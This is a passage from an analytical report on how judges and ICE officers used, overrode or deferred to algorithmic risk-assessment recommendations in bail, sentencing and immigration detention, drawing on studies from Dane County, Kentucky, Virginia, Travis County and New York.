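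It is harder to judge how the PSA would perform alone, because a commissioner decided every case in the trial. When the tool recommended a signature bond and the commissioner set cash bail, nobody knows how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate the best and worst results the tool could have achieved, given the data. Even allowing for this uncertainty, relying on the PSA alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners imposed. The PSA alone showed no clear advantage in avoiding signature bonds that ended in a new arrest.

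Whether that makes the tool worse overall depends on how bad each error is relative to the other. The data favour the commissioners if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. The data are inconclusive below that ratio, and they did not favour the tool at any ratio the researchers tested. The comparison also partly reflects the cut-off local officials chose. The framework recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while commissioners set it in 25%.

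The language model was Llama 3, which received the same nine facts as the PSA and had to choose between release and cash bail. It was also harsher than the commissioners and would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. This is a weak test of what language models can do, since Llama 3 dates from 2024 and did not receive the police account or the lawyers' arguments.

If commissioners imposed less unnecessary bail than the tool, some of their lenient overrides must have been right. But seeing the advice did not make their overrides noticeably more accurate, and studies of other courts have found that most judges who override a tool do worse than the tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the advice would help only in cases where both six-point scores were fairly high and the violence flag was present. Showing it only in those cases would have reduced the error rate by about one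 percentage point compared with never showing it.

### Limits of the trial, and results from other counties

The trial covered one county, with few decision-makers and a bail system that already released most people without payment. The PSA is an old and simple tool, and commissioners might respond differently to a system that came with explanations for its recommendations or had a much better record. The 1,891 cases are interim data, about 40% of those enrolled, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results as an illustration of the method rather than as the trial's final results.

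The same commissioners also decided cases both with and without the tool's printout. After months of reading printouts, they may have learned roughly what the tool would recommend and applied it in cases without one, which would make the measured effect too small. Ben-Michael and colleagues point to an earlier check whose results were consistent with no such carry-over between cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges and the Dane data to examine how a trial's design may alter judges' responsiveness to a tool, and therefore the estimated effect.

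The lab started similar trials in two Iowa counties in 2018. Griffin, Greiner and colleagues reported on them within the first year in *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment* (2018), at the request of the foundation behind the PSA. They warned that too few cases had finished to support any conclusion. The lab does not appear to have published final results from either county.

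*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports more useful results from a trial in four Utah counties with 9,855 first-arrest cases. Utah judges made the bail decision from a file, without a hearing or lawyers, and were much harsher than the tool. When judges did not see the tool's advice, 53% of all cases ended in cash bail even though the tool recommended release without payment. The figure was 46% when they did see it.

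| | Dane, without advice | Dane, with advice | Utah, without advice | Utah, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Judge followed a recommendation to release without payment | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
| Judge followed a recommendation against release without payment | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |

The Utah percentages in this table are calculated from the published shares of cases. Agreement was far lower in Utah than in Dane County, but the advice raised it by almost the same amount, about 6 percentage points. An auditor who ranked the two places by agreement rate would wrongly conclude that the tool had much more influence in Dane County.

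But the direction of the change differed. In both places the advice had the most effect on the recommendations that decision-makers had most often disagreed with, which were for cash bail in Dane County and for release in Utah. Utah judges moved almost entirely towards release, so the overall share of people they released without requiring payment also changed, from 18% without the advice to 24% with it. Combining the published figures gives new-arrest rates over two years of about 16% without the advice and 17% with it, a difference small enough to be chance.

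## What happened after Kentucky and Virginia adopted risk tools

Kentucky and Virginia each introduced a risk tool statewide to reduce the number of people in jail or prison, and each left the final decision to judges. Neither state randomised its cases, so the evidence on cause and effect is weaker than in Dane County. But it covers many more cases, over enough years to show whether judges kept using the advice.

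### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky had inconsistently used some form of scoring in bail decisions since the 1970s. By 2010, its jail and prison population had grown for a decade and heavily strained the state budget. The 2011 law was meant to reduce that population. It required judges to consider the risk level and recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

In the months after the law took effect, the share of people whom judges released without bail rose by 13 percentage points, and by more among those rated low or moderate risk. The Intercept (2020) took these figures from a study by law professor Megan Stevenson. Albright's later reanalysis suggests that the recommendation worked partly by changing judges' incentives.

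The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial by any route, including paying bail, rose by only four points, from 63% to 67%. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate in a policy brief on both states that it would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. The 13-point rise in lenient decisions and the four-point rise in releases do not cover exactly the same people, but they suggest that most of the additional lenient decisions went to people who would have paid bail and been released anyway. Not having to pay a $500 bail, for example, may matter a great deal to such a defendant, but it does not reduce the jail population.

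In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime both increased after the law. Some increase is likely whenever more people are free before trial, so this does not show that judges released the wrong people. People who would previously have paid bail also no longer stood to lose money if they missed court. Supporters of risk tools had hoped that better predictions would allow more releases without more misconduct, but that did not happen in Kentucky.

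By the start of 2016, more than half of the initial rise in release without bail had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. The overall release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants fell sooner, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the law. This does not show that the law increased detention, because the release rate also depends on whom the police arrest and for what. Kentucky also stopped using its original checklist in 2013, so the later figures reflect judges' responses to more than one tool.

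Kentucky judges differed widely in how often they followed the recommendation. The median judge granted release without money bail to 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, overriding the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Some judges granted it to more than 70% and others to almost none. Some of this variation may arise because counties handle different kinds of cases, but Stevenson and Doleac found similarly large differences among judges in Virginia.

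### How Virginia built a score into its sentencing guidelines

Virginia has had voluntary sentencing guidelines since the 1980s. In 1994 it abolished parole, required people to serve at least 85% of their sentences, and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, the legislature asked the new Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission to identify the lowest-risk 25% of nonviolent offenders so that judges could divert them from jail or prison. After a pilot in six court circuits, the commission launched a revised tool statewide in July 2002. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, working paper 2019, published in revised form 2024) gives the fullest account of what followed.

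The tool covered people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud who had no violent convictions and for whom the guidelines recommended jail or prison. The commission built it from 1,500 past cases to predict whether a person would be convicted of a new felony within three years of returning to the community. Points depended on the offence, gender, age, employment, marital status and criminal record.

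After a conviction, a probation officer or prosecutor filled in a set of worksheets. The cover sheet gave the judge the sentence range that the guidelines recommended. Below it was a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which the officer or prosecutor ticked if the person scored under the cut-off. For someone facing prison, meaning more than 12 months, the alternative was probation or a shorter jail term. For someone facing jail, it was probation or another sentence without custody. The score itself was further inside the packet, and it only ranked people by risk, without estimating their chance of reoffending.

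Virginia judges must give written reasons when they sentence outside the guidelines. When the box recommending diversion was ticked, both diversion and the usual range of sentences complied with the guidelines. Judges could therefore follow or ignore the recommendation without writing anything. If they followed it, they are unlikely to have done so to avoid giving written reasons.

### Sentences changed, but the totals stayed the same

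Stevenson and Doleac first compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off during the tool's first two years. Those just below it, who had the ticked box, were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The difference in sentence length was about 1.75 months, when the average sentence was just under 11 months (Stevenson and Doleac 2023, *Online Appendix*). The two groups did not differ noticeably in age, criminal record or recommended sentence, and scores did not bunch on one side of the cut-off, so staff don't seem to have adjusted scores to get particular people a ticked box.

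The tool also affected sentences for people further from the cut-off. No scores exist for people sentenced before 2002, so the researchers estimated them from age, offence and criminal record. After the tool was introduced, sentences rose by about 10% for the fifth of defendants with the highest estimated scores and fell by about 7% for the fifth with the lowest.

Even so, judges diverted only 44% of the people the tool recommended for diversion, and they also diverted 16% of the people without a ticked box. Judges would have been more lenient with low-risk people anyway, so the 28-point gap can't all be attributed to the advice. The jump at the cut-off is a better measure of the box's effect.

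The researchers measured the overall effect by comparing defendants who were eligible for the tool with those who were not, before and after 2002. The tool did not reduce incarceration. The estimate in the appendix is an increase of 1.0 percentage point, with a standard error of about 0.9, based on nearly 65,000 cases, so even a one-point fall is unlikely. The raw share of eligible people whom judges diverted also barely changed, from 34% to 33%.

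Stevenson and Doleac conclude that judges responded as much to an empty box as to a ticked one. The commission designed the box only to make sentences more lenient, but once some defendants had a tick, judges could read an empty box as a warning about the others. An example with 1,000 defendants shows how the two responses can cancel out. The percentages in the last column are Virginia's actual rates, and the other numbers are invented.

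| | Diverted before the tool | Diverted with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people who score below the cut-off | 200 (40%) | 220 (44%) |
| 500 people who score above it | 100 (20%) | 80 (16%) |
| All 1,000 | 300 | 300 |

At least 40 people receive a different kind of sentence, but the total number diverted is unchanged. The changes also cancelled out in Dane County, but the tool there recommended both cash bail and signature bonds, so it is less surprising that it moved decisions in both directions. Virginia's tool, by contrast, never recommended custody. Legislators wanted fewer people in jail, but judges used the tool to sort defendants without sending fewer to jail.

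### A tool for longer sentences, followed by shorter ones

In July 2001 Virginia had introduced a separate tool, with the opposite purpose, for people convicted of rape or sexual assault. Its cover sheet had three boxes that raised the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300% as the score passed successive cut-offs, and none that lowered the range.

At the first cut-off, judges responded as the commission intended. People just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than people just below it, and their sentences were about 34% longer. Yet among everyone convicted of rape, the incarceration rate fell by 5 percentage points after the tool was introduced, and sentences became about 24% shorter. Judges must have reduced sentences for low scorers by more than they increased them for high scorers.

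An empty box may have protected lenient judges by letting them share the blame with the tool if a defendant reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac prefer this explanation, which several judges suggested to them. They call it the Willie Horton hypothesis, after an offender who featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. It is hard to see how the tool could instead have taught judges that these defendants were less dangerous than they had thought, because it only ranked people against one another and gave no reoffending rates.

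The explanation fits the data, but nobody has tested it directly. The result also rests on a small group, since sex offenders made up only 3% of felony cases. The researchers excluded sexual assault convictions because the method for calculating the recommended sentence for that offence changed when the tool was introduced. They found no other change in sentencing policy at that time that would explain shorter sentences for rape. If the estimate is right, officials influenced sentences by introducing this advice but did not control them, because sentences moved in the opposite direction from what officials wanted.

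### What strict adherence would have done

Would incarceration have fallen if judges had simply followed the nonviolent tool? Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, conclude from simulations that it would, but that young defendants would have received longer sentences. The size of the fall depends heavily on what following the tool means. The 2023 appendix tries four versions:

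| Sentence for people below the cut-off | Sentence for people above it | Effect on the incarceration rate |
|---|---|---|
| No custody | What the judge actually gave | 19 points lower |
| No custody if the guidelines recommended jail; 12 months in jail if they recommended prison | What the judge actually gave | 7 points lower |
| No custody if the guidelines recommended jail; 12 months in jail if they recommended prison | The average for people with the same score and recommended sentence | 5 points higher |
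| No custody | The average for people with the same score and recommended sentence | 7 points lower |

In the third version, strict adherence puts more people in custody, probably because judges can no longer show mercy to people above the cutoff. If a judge sends one defendant home and sentences a similar one to eight months, the average sentence is four months. A rule that gives both defendants the average would put both in custody.

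The tool made recommendations only for people below the cut-off. Replacing the judge with the tool would therefore require another rule for everyone else, and in the simulations the choice of that rule changes the incarceration rate by as much as 12 points. The simulations also assume that prosecutors would behave as before. If a low score guaranteed diversion, some prosecutors might bring different charges or refuse certain plea deals.

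### Reoffending in Virginia and Pennsylvania

If the tool moved jail time from safer people to riskier ones, reoffending could have fallen even though the number in custody stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no drop in new felony convictions within three years of sentencing. The appendix estimate is an increase of 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. The working paper found weak signs of fewer new felony charges after five and seven years, but the updated estimates do not show them. When the researchers counted the three years from release instead of from sentencing, reconvictions rose by 1.6 points.

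People just above the cut-off served more time than people just below it and were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that custody makes people more likely to offend later, which would cancel out the crimes it prevents in the meantime.

Weak prediction is a more plausible explanation. The tool's AUC was 0.58, so it ranked the wrong person higher in about 42 of every 100 pairs, which is worse than the pretrial tools in the review by Desmarais and colleagues. The researchers' own model, a random forest (a machine learning method that combines many decision trees), reached only 0.59 even with more information, including race. They suggest that the defendants were too alike to separate easily, since all had committed lower-level nonviolent offences. Judges also had aims other than preventing crime,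 and their leniency towards young people worked against a tool that treated youth as a major risk factor.

Any benefit might also have been too small to detect. In the invented example above, 20 more low scorers avoid custody and 20 more high scorers receive it. In Virginia, the riskiest tenth of people reoffended about 14 percentage points more often than the least risky tenth. Even if all 20 swaps were between those two groups, they would prevent only about three people in 1,000 from reoffending, which is less than the standard error of the three-year estimate, about five in 1,000.

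Pennsylvania's parole board had better results. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2017) evaluated the board's use of machine learning forecasts that distinguished between likely arrests for violent and nonviolent crimes. The circumstances came close to a natural randomised experiment on release decisions. The forecasts apparently did not change the overall parole rate, but did change which prisoners the board released. On balance, the evidence suggested that re-arrests fell for both violent and nonviolent crimes.

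In both states, the advice changed individual decisions but not the total, and outcomes seemed to improve only in Pennsylvania. The more advanced method may not be the reason, since a random forest added little in Virginia. A parole board decides after a court has set the sentence, so the risk of release is probably a larger part of its decision than of a sentencing judge's. The board would then have fewer reasons to reject a forecast it believed. But this is one study of one board, and its finding on re-arrests is more tentative than its finding on releases.

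### How the effects faded

In Virginia, the jump in sentences at the tool's cut-off was largest in the first two years. It was smaller when the researchers moved their two-year window forward by one year, and in most later periods they could not distinguish it from zero. Judges also diverted a smaller share of the people the tool recommended for diversion, down from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017.

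The effect disappeared much sooner in Travis County, Texas, which introduced a pretrial risk tool overnight. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared cases just before and after the change. Bonds that required no money rose by 6.5%, and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted beyond two months. Violent crime before trial did not increase, though there were some signs that nonviolent crime did.

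| Place | Early effect | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, bail | Release without bail up 13 percentage points | More than half gone by the start of 2016 |
| Virginia, sentencing | Sentences 23% shorter just below the cut-off | Smaller within about a year, then mostly indistinguishable from zero |
| Travis County, bail | Detention down 8.5% | Gone after two months |

Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges may have used the tool while it was new and training sessions reminded them of it, or that they tried it and did not find it useful. If fear of blame had held judges back, a few well-publicised crimes by people the tool had rated low risk could have made it less useful as protection. The difference matters for control because judges who tested the advice and rejected it were exercising judgment, whereas those who forgot about it once the training ended had gone back to old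 habits. The sentencing records do not show which happened.

Some of the apparent decline may have other causes. In July 2004 Virginia raised its cut-off by three points, which extended the recommendation to people with somewhat higher scores. Judges would probably have diverted fewer of these people even if their attitude to the tool was the same. The jump at the cut-off could also shrink if judges learned general patterns of risk from the tool and stopped paying attention to its recommendation. The tool would then still influence sentences, but a comparison at the cut-off would not show this.

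In all three places, the advice had its greatest measured effect when it was new. This counts against the common worry that people check a machine's advice less and less as they get used to it. It also means that a short study could exaggerate a tool's lasting influence, and that an official who wants lasting change cannot rely on issuing a recommendation once.

### Whether judges relied on the tools too much

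Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 studies in *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Postconviction Placements, and Release* (2019). They found small reductions in detention, imprisonment and reoffending in places that adopted tools, but the reductions were no longer statistically significant once they removed the studies with a high risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, along with high override rates. They did not search the literature systematically, and they warn that their choice of studies may have affected their conclusions.

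They also see no sign that judges rely too heavily on the tools. Kentucky and Virginia support this in one respect, since judges there did not simply approve whatever was recommended. A typical Kentucky judge rejected the recommendation about two-thirds of the time, and Virginia judges rejected more than half of the recommendations for diversion. Both groups became less responsive to the tools over time.

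But in both states the recommendations that judges rejected were lenient ones. A judge who refuses to release people on a tool's advice may be strict rather than independent. A better test would be whether judges also resist advice to be harsh, but neither Kentucky's bail law nor Virginia's nonviolent tool gave such advice. The closest thing in Virginia was the empty box, and 84% of the people who had one were not diverted. Judges would have sent many of them to jail or prison anyway. But sentences for the highest-risk group also became longer after the tool was introduced, which the commission had not recommended.

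The jump at Virginia's cut-off is also a little troubling. Two people one point apart on either side of it have almost the same risk, so a judge who used the score as information would sentence them almost alike. Instead, their sentences differed by nearly a quarter. Some judges may have followed the box because they saw it as the legislature's policy. Others may have taken the tick as a fact about the defendant without looking inside the packet for the score. The sentences would look the same in either case.

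Averages can also hide over-reliance. The strictest Virginia judges diverted about 20% of the people the tool recommended for diversion, and the most lenient diverted almost 70%. Some judges near the top of that range may have followed its recommendations automatically, or they may have been lenient all along. Even a judge who usually ignored the tool could have followed it in the cases where it was wrong. To find out, researchers would need to know which recommendations were wrong, and they can't know that for people in custody because of the selective labels problem.

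Prosecutors and defense lawyers could also use the advice, because the worksheets were available during plea negotiations. About 88% of felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and in some deals the two sides agreed on a specific sentence, which the judge could only accept or reject. A prosecutor might have offered probation when the box was ticked and insisted on jail when it was empty. Staff completed the risk assessment in only about 70% of the cases that seemed to qualify, and commission officials said staff were more likely to skip it when a deal had already fixed the sentence. Prosecutors therefore made some of the decisions that the studies count as judges following or rejecting the tool.

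## What happened when officials changed the recommendation

Studies of a newly adopted tool can rarely separate the effect of its recommendations from the effect of its predictions. In two cases, officials changed the recommendations of a tool that was already in use. In June 2011, Kentucky's legislature added a recommendation for release without money bail. In June 2017, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and detains people it wants to deport, stopped its tool from recommending release.

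### A new recommendation for Kentucky's judges

Kentucky's checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions stayed the same from March 2011 to June 2013, and judges heard only the resulting risk level. Albright worked out the underlying points from court records on about 131,000 cases. She left out the many minor offences for which the same law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because that change would also have altered the mix of people reaching the judge.

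Before the law, judges granted lenient bail (release without money bail) in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. That rate then rose by about 15 percentage points, or about half, relative to high-risk cases in her difference-in-differences comparison. The recommendation covered 90% of cases, so this matches the 13-point rise in release without bail that Stevenson found statewide.

The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13. The rate of lenient bail rose from 60% to about 75% for people with a score of 0, and from 18% to about 28% for people with a score of 13. Judges treated high-risk people much as before. In Virginia, by contrast, judges seem to have taken a missing recommendation as a warning. This design is limited by having less than three months of data from before the law, a short period for checking that the two groups were moving in parallel.

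Albright's other design uses only people with risk scores near the cut-off of 14. After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it. The recommendation was not the only difference between the two groups. Those above the cut-off also had a different risk label, and about 60% of them had an earlier felony conviction, compared with 40% of those below. Both of these differences existed before the law, when the gap in lenient bail was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Judges gave lenient bail to 16% of people with a score of 14, so this is a relative increase of roughly 40%.

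### Judges who had not heard the risk level

Because the law also made the risk level a compulsory part of the phone call, some judges may have begun hearing the prediction only then. Albright estimated how often judges had already used the label by looking at the cut-off between 5 and 6 points, where it changes from "low" to "moderate" but the recommendation stays the same. Lenient bail was 7.9 percentage points more common on the "low" side before the law and 9.9 percentage points more common after it. If judges react to the label the same way whenever they hear it, they used it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9).

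The label was therefore new in the other 20% of cases, and Albright subtracts the label's effect in those cases from the 6.2 points. She can't measure the effect of the "high" label directly, but the 6.5-point gap before the law implies that it is at most about 8 points. The recommendation alone therefore raised the rate of lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30–40%, for people near the cut-off.

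The 80% figure is the least certain part of this calculation. It is based on two gaps that do not differ significantly, one of which comes from the short period before the law. If judges had been using the risk level in only 60% of cases, the same formula would lower the smaller estimate from 4.6 points to about 2, and at 50% it would be close to zero.

Albright also ran a check that does not depend on this figure. She looked at people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no risk factors, about 7% of cases. Judges could already tell that these people were low risk, so they learned almost nothing new from the prediction. Lenient bail for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, which is the better evidence that the recommendation itself changed decisions.

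### Blame and other explanations

These results make it unlikely that judges were mainly learning about risk. They fit the shared-blame model but do not show that blame was the reason.

Some judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature's policy, whether or not anyone would criticise them. Others may have been setting money bail out of habit. Before the law, a third of the people with no risk factors and only a misdemeanour charge did not get lenient bail, and judges probably did not consider many of them dangerous. Court records do not include the phone calls or the judges' thinking. A better test of whether fear of blame influenced judges would be whether they followed the recommendation more closely near an election or after local newspapers had covered a crime by someone on release.

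An older study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which Albright cites, examined cases in which someone had made an arithmetic error in calculating the sentence recommended by official guidelines. Recommendations that were too high or too low by accident still affected sentences. Respect for policy cannot easily explain this, because no legislature had chosen those numbers and a judge who had checked the calculation would have had no reason to follow them.

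### ICE's tool stops recommending release

ICE has used its tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, since 2012. An officer asks the arrested person up to 178 questions, according to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. The tool then rates the person's flight risk and danger to the public as low, medium or high. It could originally recommend detention, detention with the option of paying a bond, release, or referral to a supervisor. Officers and their supervisors make the decision. A detained person may later ask an immigration judge for release, but this can take weeks or months.

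On 5 June 2017, ICE changed its risk assessment tool so that it could only recommend detention or refer a case to a supervisor. ICE also made referrals two-thirds less frequent, so the tool began recommending detention in more than nine out of ten cases. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions just before and just after the change, using a regression discontinuity with the date in place of a score. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%.

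Before the change, officers had overridden well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. Afterwards, the tool recommended detention for many people it would previously have recommended for release or referred to a supervisor. If officers had been judging each case on its facts, they should have overridden detention recommendations much more often. They did so only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to reverse those overrides.

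Officers had disagreed mostly with release recommendations, so removing those recommendations would tend to raise the rate at which officers agreed with the tool. By that measure, the change would have looked like an improvement, even as fewer people went free.

On 5 June, the same day it changed the recommendation, ICE also changed how the tool scored flight risk. According to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, the civil liberties lawyers who later sued the agency said that the new version rated long-standing residents as high risks. Hausman cannot tell how much of the fall in releases came from the new scores rather than the missing recommendation. Kentucky's evidence is better on that point because its scoring stayed the same. But the distinction matters less for the question of control, since ICE made both changes.

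### What New York's records add

*Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* describes how ICE removed two of the tool's recommendations. In February 2015, under Obama, the tool stopped recommending bond. In June 2017, under Trump, it stopped recommending release, which left detention without bond as its only substantive recommendation.

Records from ICE's New York City office cover both changes. *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), prepared for a court case, analysed 20,433 decisions from January 2013 to September 2019. The table shows people the tool rated low for both flight risk and danger. The two rows for 2017 come from subtracting his yearly figures from his totals before and after the change.

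| Period | Low-risk people | Tool recommended release | ICE detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 37% | 44% |
| 2014 | 331 | 71% | 35% |
| 2015 | 124 | 64% | 76% |
| 2016 | 113 | 73% | 58% |
| January to 5 June 2017 | 155 | 95% | 79% |
| 6 June to December 2017 | 89 | 0% | 96% |
| 2018 | 163 | 0% | 97% |
| January to September 2019 | 70 | 0% | 96% |

Bonds almost disappeared after the tool stopped recommending them. The office offered bond to 14% of all the people it processed in 2014 and 2% in 2015. In 2016 it set bond in only one of 1,524 cases, although officers could still set one whenever they thought it right.

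The tool can't have been the whole reason, though. It had never recommended bond for the low-risk people in the table, yet the office offered bond to 36 of them in 2014, one in 2015 and none in 2016. Outright releases of low-risk people also fell sharply in 2015, when the tool was still recommending release for most of them. Managers may have told officers to be stricter. The office also handled only half as many cases in 2015 as in 2014, so it may have been arresting different people.

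In the first five months of 2017, the tool recommended release for 148 of 155 low-risk people, but the office detained 123 of the 155. More than half of the rise in detention after 2016 had therefore happened before the tool changed. Hausman's declaration exaggerates the effect of the change because it compares all decisions before June 2017 with all decisions after it. His later study avoids most of this problem by concentrating on decisions close to the date of the change.

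After June 2017, the tool did not recommend detention for most low-risk people either. In 2018 it referred 144 of the 163 to a supervisor. The office detained 158 of the 163, so supervisors must have chosen detention in nearly all of the referred cases. Automation bias cannot explain those decisions, because the tool made no recommendation in them. The supervisors either wanted to detain these people or were following a policy they had learned about outside the tool.

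### The court case

An ICE spokesman defended the 2017 change, telling Vice, "Final custody decisions are always made by ICE deportation officers." In February 2020 the New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, a group of public defenders, sued on behalf of people detained by ICE's New York office. They said the office had an unannounced policy of releasing almost nobody, although the law required an individual decision in each case.

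The government mainly argued that no such policy existed. Its lawyers said a supervisor made the final decision after using the tool, which left authority "squarely in the hands of ICE personnel". A senior official at the office swore that staff considered each person's circumstances. He pointed out that most of the people arrested in 2019 had a conviction or a pending criminal charge.

In *Velesaca v. Decker*, the federal judge Hellerstein (2020) ruled for the detainees at a preliminary stage, relying on the figures in Hausman's declaration. He reasoned that criminal records could explain the rise in detention only if the share of arrested people who had them had also jumped around 2017, which the government did not claim. He wrote that the agency "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* had accepted a judge's own account of how much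 a score had influenced him, but Hellerstein had thousands of decisions to examine and gave them more weight than an official's description of how the office worked.

He did not need to decide whether the software or some other instruction had caused the change. His order told the New York office to stop using any practice stricter than those it used before 6 June 2017. That was a low standard, because the office had been detaining about four-fifths of low-risk people in the months before that date.

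The order was also hard to enforce. The government appealed, then withdrew its appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, and the two sides settled in 2022. In March 2025 the detainees' lawyers returned to court. They said the office had released one person and offered bond to no one between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). A judge again ordered ICE to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

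### How control passes to whoever sets the recommendation

In both cases, judges and officers kept their full legal authority. A Kentucky judge could still require money bail from any defendant, and an ICE officer could still order a release, subject to a supervisor. But most of them did not fully counteract the new recommendations, so officials could change the total number of people released by changing what the tool recommended.

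Comparing how far decisions moved with how far they would have moved if everyone had obeyed gives a rough measure of the officials' share of control. If Kentucky's judges had always followed the recommendation, lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk people would have risen from 31% to 100%, or by 69 points. It rose by about 15, so the legislature got roughly a fifth of the change it recommended. At ICE, about 10% of decisions were releases before the change, and that share fell by about half. The comparison is inexact, since the ICE figure includes the effect of the new scores and the Kentucky figure includes judges who were hearing the risk level for the first time. Still, officials in both places had partial control.

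Even a tool that only partly determines decisions can affect many people when a whole agency uses it. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the ICE tool recommended detention for 339,478 people, according to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, which summarises a report by the government's inspector general. ICE released only 3% of them. A change of five percentage points in that rate would affect more than 8,000 people a year, an influence no single officer has.

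Kentucky made its change much more openly than ICE did. Its legislature passed a law that anyone could read and that voters could hold against the legislators who passed it. ICE edited its software without announcing the change. The public learned of it from a 2018 news report, according to a filing in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, a lawsuit over the agency's records. The tool's method stayed unpublished until Evans and Koulish obtained it and described it in *Manipulating Risk* (2020).

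The government accepted in Hellerstein's court that a policy of releasing nobody would conflict with existing law and regulations, at least without notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers the public's responses before adopting it. Hausman suggests that policy changes made through an algorithm should be as transparent as any others. ICE was not well organised for this, because the office that oversaw the tool had disbanded in January 2017, five months before the change. HSToday reports that ICE never gave the job to another office. The inspector general recommended that it do so, and the official page for *ICE's Risk Classification Assessment Process Was Not Consistently Used* lists that recommendation as open.

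Even when a public law sets the recommendation, an agency can still change who receives it. Kentucky's law recommended lenient bail for "low" and "moderate" cases, but the state's pretrial agency decided how many points made someone high risk. In March 2011, three months before the law took effect, a revision raised that line from 13 points to 14 and changed the weights of several questions. A pending case, for example, went from 5 points to 7. That revision affected only the label that judges heard. Once the law was in effect, a similar update would also have changed who was recommended for lenient bail, without a vote in the legislature.

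### Officers are not judges

ICE officers answer to supervisors, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how independent judges would act. Hausman knows of no court in which judges almost never override a tool's advice to detain, and he suggests that the officers' behaviour may reflect their lack of independence. An officer who expects a supervisor to reverse a release has little reason to order one, so the recommendation works partly as an instruction.

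This bears more on why the officers followed the tool than on who had control. Whether they followed it from obedience, habit or trust, officials increased detention by rewriting it. In Kentucky, a recommendation also influenced judges who did not report to the people who wrote it, though their decisions changed by a smaller share of the largest possible change.

The objection that the officers would have detained people anyway is harder to answer. *The Human Factor*, a study of how officers and supervisors used the tool, suggests that their own political preferences influenced decisions. *Punishing with Impunity* notes that the government originally intended the tool to reduce detention, and concludes that officers defeated that reform by using detention punitively. New York's records from early 2017 fit this view, because the office was detaining most low-risk people while the tool recommended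 releasing nearly all of them.

But the New York office had detained only 35% of low-risk people in 2014, so its officers were not going to detain everyone whatever the tool recommended. In Hausman's wider data, releases fell by half at one date, which a gradual hardening of attitudes would not produce. Some releases must have depended on the old version of the tool or on something else that ICE changed at the same time, such as an unpublished instruction to staff. Hausman's method cannot rule out such a change.

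The officers' preferences probably affected how much the advice changed decisions. Kentucky's recommendation pushed judges towards leniency that many had resisted, and much of its effect later faded. In New York, where supervisors favoured detention and could reverse a release, the office was still detaining 96% of low-risk people more than two years after the change. An agency that wants such an office to detain more people may only need to edit the tool, but one that wants more releases would probably also have to persuade the officers and their supervisors.

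## How often people override, and whether their overrides are better

ICE officers rejected most of their tool's advice to release people and almost none of its advice to detain them. Elsewhere, officials reject from about 5% to 70% of the advice they get. These rates don't show whether the officials had good reasons. The most careful study of that question looked at bail judges and found that about nine in ten did worse than the tool when they overrode it.

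### How often officials reject the advice

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges receive a printed report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) studies a southeastern county that uses the PSA. Judges there hear a recommendation from pretrial staff, who can advise detention even though the PSA's grid contains no recommendation to detain. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compares about 252,000 decisions with the recommendations of a local tool that predicts only whether people will return to court.

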